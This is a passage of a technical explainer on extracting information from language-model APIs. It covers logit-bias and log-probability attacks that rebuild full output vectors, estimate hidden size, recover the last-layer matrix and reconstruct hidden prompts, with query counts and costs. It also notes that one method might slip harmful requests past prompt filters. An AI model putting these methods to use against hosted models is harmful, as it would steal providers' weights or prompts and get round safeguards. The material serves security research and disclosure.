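This still holds if an API rescales the probabilities of the tokens it returns so that they sum to 1, since rescaling only adds another constant to each log-probability. With the fixed set {2, 4}, both toy prompts give 0.4 and −0.4. These values are linear in the hidden state, with the same matrix for every prompt, although they differ from the tokens' entries in the full centered vector, which are 0.8 and 0. Methods that collect a few tokens per query rely on the same cancellation when they include a common reference token in each answer.

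More generally, log-probabilities and logits give the same value for any weighted sum whose weights add up to zero. Greenacre calls such a sum a log-contrast. If the weights add up to anything else, L does not cancel.

### How many tokens are enough

From m tokens we can form m(m − 1)/2 differences, but only m − 1 of them are independent, since the rest follow by addition and subtraction. Greenacre shows this with four budget items, where three log-ratios generate all six. The hidden state has d unknown entries, so solving for it with linear equations requires d independent differences, and therefore d + 1 tokens.

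In the toy model, d is 2 and three tokens suffice. For the first prompt, tokens 1, 2 and 4 give two differences. Subtracting the corresponding rows of W gives

ℓ₁ − ℓ₄ = 2h₁ = 1.2

ℓ₂ − ℓ₄ = h₂ = 0.8

so h = (0.6, 0.8), without the log-probability of token 3. Two tokens would have given one equation for two unknowns. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) assume access to a fixed set of at least d tokens, but the linear calculation needs one more to cancel L.

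An attacker who doesn't know W can't solve for h this way. However, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that the alr values of d tokens equal the hidden state h multiplied by a fixed d × d matrix. If that matrix is invertible, these d differences contain the same information as h, and the remaining log-probabilities are redundant.

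Invertibility depends on which tokens the attacker picks. Nazir and colleagues got better results with d + 100 random tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary. They suspect that some of the first d tokens have nearly dependent rows in W, so that their differences carry almost the same information.

Nazir and colleagues' application tests whether the short version is enough in practice. They trained a model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the short version of another model's log-probabilities, and compared it with an earlier method that used the full vector. With one generation step each, the short version recovered 24.3 percent of held-out prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, against 17.0 percent for the full vector. For the base version of Llama 2, the figures were 27.0 and 26.6 percent. The short version contains no extra information, so its lead on the chat model probably comes from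 its format being easier to learn from, as they suggest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that the short version would need about 4,600 log-probabilities per step instead of 100,277.

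## Rebuilding the full output vector from a restricted API

Centering requires the log-probability of every token, and even the shorter vectors of Nazir and colleagues require several thousand log-probabilities. OpenAI's API returned five per position when researchers began working on this problem, and it returns at most 20 today. A customer learns only that every other token's log-probability is no higher than the lowest one returned.

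The logit bias, which programmers use to ban words or force an answer into a fixed format, closed this gap. Carlini and colleagues report that in early 2024 OpenAI accepted biases between −100 and 100 for up to 300 tokens per query. The API added these biases to the logits before softmax and then listed the most likely tokens, so a customer could choose which tokens appeared in the list.

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris et al., 2023) described this use of the logit bias. Its method needed one query per token if the API returned the top two log-probabilities, and more if the API returned none. Two papers from 2024 made the method cheaper and more precise.

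### Comparing each token with a reference

Let R be the most likely token for some prompt, and let i be a token whose logit we want. We add a bias B to token i that is large enough to lift it into the list. The bias changes the log normalizer to some new value L′, so the API returns

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − L′

y_R = z_R − L′

Both values come from the same answer and contain the same L′, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

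z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

Carlini and colleagues print this equation with −B instead of +B. The equivalent formula from Finlayson and colleagues (2024) has the correct sign, and a check on the toy model confirms it.

Suppose the toy API returns only the top two log-probabilities. Without a bias, it returns −0.699 for token 1 and −1.099 for token 2. With B = 10 on token 3, the logits become 2.6, 2.2, 9.4 and 1.4, and the API returns −0.002 for token 3 and −6.802 for token 1. Then y₁ − y₃ = −6.8, and adding 10 gives the original logit difference, 2.6 − (−0.6) = 3.2. Subtracting 10 instead would give −16.8.

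A third query with the bias on token 4 gives a difference of 1.2. The customer now has all four logits relative to token 1 and can center them as before.

The bias must be large enough to move the token into the list the API returns. A bias of 2 would raise token 3 only to 1.4, so the API would still list tokens 1 and 2. A bias larger than necessary does not change the result in exact arithmetic, because the formula subtracts it out.

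If the API returns K values, we can bias K − 1 tokens at once and keep the last place for the reference token, so each query yields K − 1 logits. With K = 5 and a vocabulary of 100,000, one full vector takes 25,000 queries. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) estimated that 4,096 such vectors would cost $512 at prices like those of gpt-3.5-turbo, or about 12 cents each. An attacker who already has d full vectors can use the linear constraints on the model's outputs to compute most of each later vector.

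Much of the price was overhead, because customers pay per token and Carlini and colleagues counted seven extra tokens in every query to gpt-3.5-turbo. A one-token prompt with a one-token reply was therefore billed as nine tokens and revealed four logits. They lowered the cost per logit by making replies longer. A strong bias made the model repeat one token, while a weaker bias put four other tokens in the top five but not first. Each position in the reply then revealed four logits for the prompt plus the tokens already written. Ten positions would cost 18 tokens and reveal 40 logits.

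### Using all K values

The reference token takes up one place in every answer. Both 2024 papers also derive a formula that does without it and recovers K logits per query. Let S be the total probability that the API reports for the K biased tokens, which is the sum of exp(yⱼ) over the list. The original log-probability of each listed token is then

ℓᵢ = yᵢ − B − log(1 − (1 − e⁻ᴮ)S)

To derive it, let P be the total probability of the K tokens before the bias. The bias multiplies their exponentials by eᴮ and leaves the others unchanged, so softmax divides by D = eᴮP + 1 − P, and yᵢ = ℓᵢ + B − log D. We don't know P, but S = eᴮP/D, and the unbiased tokens have total probability 1 − S = (1 − P)/D. Adding e⁻ᴮS to 1 − S gives 1/D, which is the expression inside the logarithm.

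The formula is exact but sensitive to rounding error. The list by itself shows only how the K tokens compare with one another. Comparing them with the rest of the vocabulary requires 1 − S, the small probability left for the unbiased tokens. A large B pushes S toward 1, so computing 1 − S means subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which loses most of their significant digits.

In the toy model with B = 10 on token 3, the API returns y₃ = −0.00219, and the formula correctly gives ℓ₃ = −3.899. If the API rounds to three decimals, it returns −0.002, and the formula gives −3.809. The reference-token method still gives 3.200 after the same rounding. With B = 20, y₃ is about −0.0000001, which an API that rounds to six decimals would report as 0. The formula would then give ℓ₃ = 0, which means a probability of 1 for the least likely token.

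A smaller bias would keep more digits but might not lift the tokens into the list. Carlini and colleagues describe two solutions from other researchers. One program starts with a low bias for the whole vocabulary and raises it only for tokens that have not yet appeared. The other needs a rough estimate of the token's log-probability and uses its negative as the bias. This puts the biased probability near one half, where 1 − S keeps its digits. For token 3 of the toy model, a bias of 3.9 gives a probability of 0.505.

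A general version of the method covers attackers who can't control which tokens the API lists or which biases it applies. Each returned value gives one linear equation in the exponentials of the logits. With one exponential set to 1, v − 1 independent equations determine the rest, and a least-squares fit to additional API answers reduces the error.

### When the API returns one value or none

An API could return only the log-probability of the most likely token and allow no bias other than −1. Even this reveals every logit in principle. Lowering token t by 1 shrinks the log normalizer slightly, so the log-probability of the top token rises slightly. If it is y before the change and y′ after, the probability of token t is

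p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

Carlini and colleagues call this quantity a log-probability in their main text, but their derivation shows that it is the probability itself. In the toy model, lowering token 3's logit moves the top value from −0.6993 to −0.6864, and the formula correctly gives token 3's probability as 0.020. The method works poorly for rare tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a hundred million, lowering its logit would move the top value by about 0.000000006, which most rounding would hide.

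Some APIs accept a bias but return no log-probabilities. At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the largest logit, so a customer can raise the bias on token i until the model picks that token instead of its usual choice. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between the two logits. In the toy model, a customer who tries biases of 4, 2, 3 and 3.5 on token 3 finds that only 4 and 3.5 make the model pick it. The gap therefore lies between 3 and 3.5, and each further query halves that interval.

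Repeatedly halving an interval of width 100 until it is a millionth wide takes about 27 queries per token, or about 2.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) estimated 800,000 queries, or eight per token. They seem to have used a base-10 logarithm instead of base 2.

Searching for many tokens at once is much faster. If we bias several hundred tokens and the model picks token k, then zₖ + bₖ is at least as large as zⱼ + bⱼ for every other token j, so one answer provides hundreds of inequalities. Carlini and colleagues combine the inequalities from all queries into upper and lower bounds for each logit. Computing these bounds is a shortest-path problem, and a computer can update them about as fast as the API answers.

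Their first version sets each bias from the midpoint of the token's current interval. The API then returns tokens with wide intervals too often, so its answers carry less information than they could. Their better version chooses biases that give all the tokens a roughly equal chance of being returned.

### How precise the methods are

Carlini and colleagues compared recovered logits with the true ones and counted how many bits agreed on average. Each additional bit of agreement halves the error, and ten bits give about three decimal digits of precision.

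| Method | What the API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top 5 log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| K logits per query | Top 5 log-probabilities | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 on one token | Top log-probability | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | Chosen token only | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens at once, midpoint biases | Chosen token only | 15.7 | 5.4 |
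| Many tokens at once, equal chances | Chosen token only | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The reference-token method used the fewest queries per logit and was the most precise. It recovered 23 bits, or about seven decimal digits, which is close to the limit of a 32-bit floating-point number. The K-per-query formula should have needed only 0.2 queries per logit, but the attackers often had to repeat queries with a different bias, and they recovered only half as many bits.

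Withholding log-probabilities reduces the attacker's precision by only five bits and raises the number of queries only about 15-fold, from 25,000 to 370,000 for 100,000 tokens. An answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits of information. Assuming that logits are independent and evenly spread over a range of 100, Carlini and colleagues calculate from this that recovering a logit to 18 bits takes at least about three queries, close to the 3.7 they achieved. Real logits cluster, so an attacker who exploited that might need fewer than three.

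### Endpoints with several slightly different outputs

These methods combine thousands of answers, so they assume that every answer comes from the same logits. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's API sometimes returned different values for identical queries. They suggest that several copies of the model might run on different hardware, each with small rounding differences. OpenAI still warns in its current reference that it can't guarantee identical results, even for a fixed random seed.

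They model such an endpoint as a set of n fixed outputs from which the API picks one at random. To tell which output each response came from, they leave the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. Biasing other tokens shifts both tokens' log-probabilities equally, so the difference between them stays the same and can serve as a label for the output.

Suppose the toy model runs on two machines, and the log-probabilities of tokens 1 and 2 differ by 0.400 on one and by 0.401 on the other. An API that returns three values would list both tokens along with the one we biased. We group the responses by the difference between tokens 1 and 2 and rebuild the vector from a single group.

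The second unbiased token takes another place in the list, so each query yields K − 2 logits, and the total is about nv/(K − 2) queries. With four copies, K = 5 and 100,000 tokens, that is 133,000 queries instead of 25,000. The estimated price of 4,096 vectors rises from $512 to $2,724. Sorting works only if there are few copies and each always gives the same answer. If every query had its own random error, no two answers would share a label, and the attacker would have to average repeated answers instead.

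### What OpenAI changed in 2024

OpenAI had already removed one convenient method in 2023, when it stopped accepting two of its API settings in combination. Together, they had returned log-probabilities for every token of the prompt as well as the reply, so one long query could replace many short ones.

In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack to the affected companies before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the top log-probabilities. If the toy API worked this way, a bias of 10 on token 3 would make the model choose token 3, but the list would still show tokens 1 and 2 at −0.699 and −1.099. This change blocks the reference-token method, the K-per-query formula and the method with a bias of −1, since all three depend on how the bias changes the returned values.

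Finlayson and colleagues (2025) nevertheless write that OpenAI's logit bias lets users find the log-probability of any token, and cite Morris and colleagues for the method. The two accounts are compatible because a bias that doesn't change the reported log-probabilities can still change which token the model picks, and the binary search of Morris and colleagues uses only the model's pick. Carlini and colleagues developed their own searches for this situation.

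OpenAI's API reference describes a bias between −100 and 100 that the API adds to the logits "prior to sampling", but does not specify whether the reported log-probabilities include it.

### Who returns log-probabilities in 2026

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, points out that the interface determines how much an outsider can observe. Access to log-probabilities has changed often, and the newest models tend to return fewer of them or none.

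In July 2025, Dong announced log-probabilities for Vertex AI, with up to 20 alternatives per position, and demonstrated the feature on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) therefore overstated the case that October when they called OpenAI "the only major commercial provider that allows access to logprobs". They added that even OpenAI's access covered only a handful of models and required workarounds.

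They could easily have overlooked Google, because access there was erratic. In a forum thread titled *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer describes the feature appearing, disappearing and moving between Google's two APIs over almost a year. In another, *Get logprobs at output token level*, one developer reached a daily limit after three calls, and another got an error message that several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models did not support the feature. A limit that low would also rule out any method that needs thousands of answers.

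The lack of log-probabilities in Google's newer models seems to be deliberate. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether it was a bug or a decision. Someone replied that it was intended and applied to all 3.X models. The reply doesn't identify its author as a Google employee, so it is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it agrees with what J_Kvt observed. A user in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* also found that Google's newer API had dropped the log-probability settings.

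OpenAI provides log-probabilities for GPT-6 only when reasoning effort is "none", a rule that predates the model. According to *Using GPT-5.4*, requesting log-probabilities at any other setting produces an error for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, and the original GPT-5 models reject these requests at every setting. *Using GPT-5.6* lists "none" among that model's settings without mentioning log-probabilities, but the rule probably applied there too, since it appears in the guides to both earlier and later models.

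| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | None |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chosen token and up to 20 alternatives |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | None, according to forum posts |

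OpenAI's guides don't explain the rule. Reasoning would complicate reconstruction even if the API returned log-probabilities. A reasoning model writes hidden text before its visible answer, and that text can differ between queries. When it does, the first visible token follows a different context, so the log-probabilities from those queries would not describe a single vector of logits.

Documentation and practice also differ. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users testing models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 could generally get the chosen token's log-probability, but requests for several alternatives often failed with a server error. Results changed over the course of the thread, which suggests faults in the service rather than a policy. The latest version of OpenAI's API reference uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example and still includes a field for log-probabilities.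 It also warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting, so GPT-6.2 Astra may not return log-probabilities even though the field exists.

A model can also accept a logit bias without returning log-probabilities. A user's table in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows this combination for gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in July 2026. Other companies still document both settings. For example, the Weights & Biases API reference lists logit bias, log-probabilities and the number of top alternatives to return.

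## The linear constraints: outputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace

The centered logits depend linearly on the d numbers in the hidden state h:

Cz = CWh

The right side is a weighted sum of the d columns of CW, with the entries of h as the weights. Every centered output is therefore a weighted sum of the same d vectors, whatever the prompt. The set of all such sums is the output subspace, which passes through the origin of v-dimensional space.

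If CW has full column rank, the points of this subspace satisfy v − d independent linear equations. In the toy model, the rows of CW are (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0), so the centered logits are 2h₁, h₂, −2h₁ − h₂ and 0. With v = 4 and d = 2 there are two equations. If a₁ to a₄ are the centered logits, then for every prompt

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 0

a₄ = 0

The first equation holds for any model, because centering makes the entries sum to zero. The second comes from this particular W. The centered logits for the two toy prompts, (1.2, 0.8, −2.0, 0) and (−1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0), satisfy both equations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 128,256 − 8,192 = 120,064 such equations.

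The second equation can also be written without centering, as 3ℓ₄ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃, which means that token 4's log-probability is the average of the other three. For the first prompt, both sides equal −5.697. We can rewrite every equation except the first this way, so raw log-probabilities satisfy v − d − 1 linear equations.

### The softmax bottleneck

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* named this limit and treated it as a weakness of language models. Suppose a matrix contains the true log-probabilities of the next token after many different texts, with one row per text. As *MultiHashFormer* (2026) restates the condition, a model can match these log-probabilities only if adding a constant to each row can reduce the matrix's rank to d or less. Natural language may not meet this condition, and according to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026),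 that possibility led the earlier researchers to look for ways around the bottleneck.

The bottleneck restricts whole distributions more than it restricts the top token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that even with d = 2, a model can in principle identify the most likely token and match its probability as closely as we like.

A particular W can still prevent some tokens from ever being the most likely. In the toy model, token 4's row of W, (1, 1), is the average of the other three rows. Its centered logit is therefore always 0 and the other three sum to zero, so at least one of them is always as high as token 4's or higher. More generally, a token whose row lies inside the region spanned by other tokens' rows can never be the most likely. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) note that an outsider can find such tokens from the output subspace alone, and could use them to provoke unexpected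 behavior, since the model can't easily produce them.

### Counting the dimensions

An outsider who doesn't know d can estimate the dimension of the subspace by computing the rank of a matrix whose columns are n centered outputs. This matrix is CWH, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. Its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is at most d. It equals d if CW has full column rank and the prompts produce d linearly independent hidden states. Carlini and colleagues consider it very unlikely that either condition fails in a large model.

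Suppose a third toy prompt has hidden state (0, 1). Its logits are 1, 2, 0 and 1, and its centered logits are (0, 1, −1, 0), which is 0.625 times the sum of the first two centered outputs. The third output therefore adds no new direction, and neither would a fourth, so the count stops at d = 2.

The same linear relation doesn't hold for raw log-probabilities. The third prompt's log-probabilities are −1.627, −0.627, −2.627 and −1.627, but the same combination of the first two outputs gives −2.195, −1.195, −3.195 and −2.195, which is too low by 0.568 for every token. The log normalizer L isn't linear in the hidden state, so the raw vectors also vary along the direction of **1**, which generally raises the rank to d + 1. Centering removes the extra dimension, as does subtracting the log-probability of a fixed reference token.

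With real data, rounding errors keep each column from being an exact combination of the others, so the exact rank is useless and we use singular values instead. These measure how far the columns of a matrix extend along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which they extend furthest. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

For the three centered toy outputs, the singular values are 2.79, 1.59 and 0. If the API rounded its probabilities to three decimals, the singular values would be 2.80, 1.59 and 0.0004. The third is no longer zero, but it is about 4,000 times smaller than the second, while the first is less than twice the second. Carlini and colleagues divide each singular value by the next and take d to be the position just before the largest drop.

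The drop appears only if n is larger than d. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 outputs, all the singular values are large, so d could be anything above n. With more outputs, the number of large singular values stays at 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) recommend collecting about 1,000 more outputs than d. On smaller Pythia models, with hidden sizes from 512 to 1,024, they found the drop exactly at d.

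The outputs for a fixed set of somewhat more than d tokens have the same rank as the outputs for the whole vocabulary, unless the chosen rows of W happen to have lower rank than W. Finding d therefore takes much less work than recovering W.

### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

We can also use the rank to infer which normalization a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which confines x̂ to a (d − 1)-dimensional plane through the origin. The scale γ tilts this plane and the shift β moves it off the origin, so the hidden states can span all d dimensions again. Similarly, a sheet of paper has two dimensions, but if we hold it above a table, the lines from a corner of the table to points on the sheet span three.

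Subtracting the average output from every output cancels β and moves the plane back to the origin. The rank therefore falls by one, to d − 1. RMSNorm does not confine x̂ to a plane, so with enough outputs the rank stays at d.

In two dimensions, for example, LayerNorm's normalized vector x̂ can only be (0.707, −0.707) or its negative. If γ has no effect and β = (1, 1), the hidden states are (1.707, 0.293) and (0.293, 1.707), which have rank 2 because they are linearly independent. Subtracting their average, (1, 1), leaves a vector and its negative, which have rank 1. The toy model uses RMSNorm instead, and its three outputs still have rank 2 after we subtract their average.

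Carlini and colleagues first subtracted a single output instead of the average, which in theory also cancels β. This always worked at 32-bit precision, but they needed the average for models that run at lower precision. The test correctly identified LayerNorm in GPT-2 and Pythia and RMSNorm in LLaMA. It also found LayerNorm in ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models available only through the API. To check for false alarms, they tried a version of Gopher that combines RMSNorm with shift terms, and the rank did not fall. They couldn't test OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo models because they had already deleted those models' outputs for security reasons.

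### Recovering the output matrix up to an invertible matrix

The singular value decomposition also yields a version of the last layer. It writes the matrix of outputs as

CWH = UΣVᵀ

where Σ contains the d nonzero singular values, and U and V each have d perpendicular columns of length 1. Multiplying both sides by V gives

UΣ = CW(HV) = CWG

The attacker can compute the left side, which equals the centered output matrix times an unknown but invertible d × d matrix G = HV.

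In the toy model we can skip the decomposition and use the first two centered outputs as columns. The resulting matrix has rows (1.2, −1.2), (0.8, 0.8), (−2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0). It equals CW times the matrix whose columns are the hidden states (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The customer knows the four rows but not these hidden states, so they can't recover CW.

More outputs would not help, since for any invertible G

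CWh = (CWG)(G⁻¹h)

For any invertible matrix G, a model with output matrix CWG and hidden states G⁻¹h would produce the same outputs as one with CW and h. The linear constraints therefore determine the subspace but not its coordinates. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, G has about 67 million entries, compared with 1.05 billion in W. The quadratic constraint can reduce this ambiguity to an orthogonal transformation.

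Carlini and colleagues measured accuracy on open models by finding the G that brought their recovered matrix closest to the true W and calculating the remaining root-mean-square (RMS) error.

| Model | True hidden size | Recovered size | RMS error of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
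| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A randomly initialized matrix would have an error of about 2 × 10⁻², 30 to 700 times larger than the errors in the table.

Five of the six sizes were correct to within one, but the result for GPT-2 Small was 11 too low. Carlini and colleagues collected that model's hidden states for 10,000 queries. At the model's default precision, these states had only 757 independent directions. At 64-bit precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen had far smaller singular values than the rest. The attack had correctly measured the number of dimensions the model used in practice, which can be smaller than the number in its design.

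### OpenAI's models in 2024

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its production models available on January 1, 2024. They applied the reference-token method to lists of five log-probabilities, using the longer replies that made each query cheaper.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost to find size | RMS error of W | Cost to recover W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | $4 |
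| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. Finding them took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each gpt-3.5-turbo model. According to the paper's text, recovering the whole layer also worked for all five models, but its results table marks that attack as not implemented for the last three, to protect their weights. The paper therefore demonstrates recovery of W only for ada and babbage, which were both small and old by then.

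In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues (2024) independently collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit and guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two. They attributed the excess to corrupted outputs, each of which can add a dimension, so 504 of them would make a size of 4,096 look like 4,600. Some corruption is plausible because the API had also returned inconsistent answers to identical queries.

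The argument from powers of two is fairly weak, though. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a size of 1,536, and two of the four original LLaMA models have sizes of 5,120 and 6,656. These sizes are multiples of 128 but not powers of two. The same is true of 4,608, which lies inside the measured range, so the drop may have been at the true size, with no corrupted outputs.

The withheld figure might not settle this, because OpenAI confirmed it for two other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, and Finlayson and colleagues warn that the model's size could have changed between versions. They also infer that the model had about 7 billion parameters, but that estimate depends on the guess of 4,096. If the model is a mixture of experts, which uses different parts of its network for different tokens, the estimate would cover only the parameters active for each token.

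### Hidden size from one log-probability per token

These attacks relied on a logit bias that changed the reported log-probabilities. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hidden size without any bias, using only the log-probability of each generated token.

Their method sends the same prompt up to a million times and records which tokens come back. To get varied tokens, they use a temperature of 2 and strange prompts that mix, for example, emoji, Braille and Arabic letters. They repeat this for up to 20,000 prompts, then discard prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared for every remaining prompt. This leaves a complete matrix of log-probabilities that is smaller than the full one but, given enough sampling, still has more than d rows and columns. They then look for the drop in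 its smoothed spectrum and round the result to a multiple of 128. They don't center the log-probabilities, but the extra dimension hardly matters after rounding.

Estimates of hidden size for 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters had an average error of 23 percent. Four estimates were exact and 12 were within 10 percent. The worst errors, 49 to 64 percent, came from conventional models in the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the largest budget produced too few shared tokens for the spectrum to level off at the true size of 4,096.

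Ellis and colleagues typically needed around 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as one of Carlini and colleagues' attacks. At one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, for an estimate that could be far off. Carlini and colleagues paid $200 for an exact answer. The method also can't be used on models that return no log-probabilities.

### Filling in missing tokens

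An attacker who has collected d linearly independent full outputs can write any later output as a linear combination of them. Finding the d coefficients takes d differences between log-probabilities, which requires the log-probabilities of d + 1 tokens.

Suppose the toy customer has full outputs for the first two prompts, and for the third prompt knows only that tokens 1, 2 and 4 have log-probabilities of −1.627, −0.627 and −1.627. Relative to token 4, tokens 1 and 2 are at 0 and 1. In the first output they were at 1.2 and 0.8, and in the second at −1.2 and 0.8. The coefficients x₁ and x₂ therefore satisfy

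1.2x₁ − 1.2x₂ = 0

0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1

and both equal 0.625. Token 3 was at −2.0 in the first output and 0.4 in the second, so in the third it must be at 0.625 × (−2.0 + 0.4) = −1. Its log-probability is −1.627 − 1 = −2.627, which is correct. The customer never needed W or the hidden states.

Finlayson and colleagues (2024) proposed this method, although they count d tokens rather than d + 1.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 and d = 4,096, the reference-token method needs about 1,000 queries for each new output instead of 25,000. When the API returns no log-probabilities, the best search takes 3.7 queries per logit, so it would need about 15,000 queries instead of 370,000. The first d outputs still require the full number of queries, but one person could collect and publish them for everyone else to use until the provider changes the last layer.

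### Reconstructing prompts

Nazir and colleagues also used their shortened outputs, with about d numbers per step, to reconstruct hidden prompts from many steps of a reply instead of one. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that shortened outputs for 21 steps would cost less than one full vector.

A reconstruction model trained on 32 steps of Llama 2 Chat's replies and given 64 steps in testing recovered 51 percent of held-out prompts exactly, compared with 24 percent for the one-step version. On a separate set of programming prompts, it recovered 60 percent, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method. The extra steps help partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they reply.

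The method was much less successful on system messages, the hidden instructions that companies give their models and the most obvious target for such an attack. It also transferred poorly. A model trained on Llama 2 and applied to Mistral 7B without retraining did worse than an earlier method that uses only the text of the replies.

### Low rank across whole sequences

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) asked whether something similar holds for longer continuations in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built a matrix with one row for each opening text and one column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the centered logit of that token after the opening and the continuation.

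The last layer does not force this matrix to have low rank, because the continuation passes through the whole network before the model computes the logits. Even so, low-rank matrices approximated it well in all the trained models tested. For OLMo-7B, an open model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.54. If singular values fall faster than i^−0.5, a fixed rank achieves a given accuracy however large the matrix becomes, but if they fall more slowly, the necessary rank grows with the matrix. Most trained models had exponents only slightly above 0.5, while an untrained one had an exponent of 0.37. The low-rank pattern is therefore approximate and comes from training, unlike the exact limit of d for a single token, which the architecture imposes.

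Golowich and colleagues used the pattern to continue one text using a model's logits for other texts. They expressed the opening of a Wikipedia passage as a weighted combination of nonsense texts, added up the model's logits for those texts with the same weights, and sampled from the result. The continuations clearly drew on the original passage. The researchers suggest that this method could get harmful requests past filters that inspect prompts, but they didn't test it. Calculating the weights also required queries containing the original text, although they expect a different model could supply the weights.

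In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a close copy of any model with this structure from full log-probability vectors. The proof requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank increases. In the model they measured, the error fell only as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank.

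## The quadratic constraint: centered logits lie on an ellipsoid

The linear equations allow outputs that the model cannot produce. In the toy model, the centered logits (2.4, 1.6, −4.0, 0) sum to zero and end in 0, so they satisfy both equations. They require the hidden state (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, but every hidden state of the toy model has length 1.

The fixed length supplies one more equation. Since a₁ = 2h₁ and a₂ = h₂, the condition h₁² + h₂² = 1 becomes

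(a₁/2)² + a₂² = 1

The first toy prompt has a₁ = 1.2 and a₂ = 0.8, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, while the impossible output gives 4. The quadratic constraint is the equation of an ellipse in two dimensions and of an ellipsoid in more than two. The outputs of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 satisfy 120,064 linear equations but only one quadratic equation.

### From the sphere to the ellipsoid

Carlini and colleagues described this surface in an appendix, and Finlayson and colleagues (2025) wrote a paper about it. Each operation after the normalization changes the shape in a simple way. Because γ and β have no effect in the toy model, the following table uses a variant with γ = (2, 1) and β = (0, 0.5).

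| Quantity | Value for x̂ = (0.6, 0.8) | All possible values |
|---|---|---|
| x̂ | (0.6, 0.8) | Circle of radius 1 |
| γ ⊙ x̂ | (1.2, 0.8) | Ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1 |
| γ ⊙ x̂ + β | (1.2, 1.3) | The same ellipse, centered at (0, 0.5) |
| Logits z | (4.9, 3.8, −1.2, 2.5) | Ellipse in four-dimensional space |
| Centered logits Cz | (2.4, 1.3, −3.7, 0) | Ellipse among the vectors that sum to zero |

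The variant's outputs satisfy (a₁/4)² + (a₂ − 0.5)² = 1.

For the general case, let M be the matrix CW with each column multiplied by the matching entry of γ, and let b = CWβ. Then

Cℓ = Mx̂ + b

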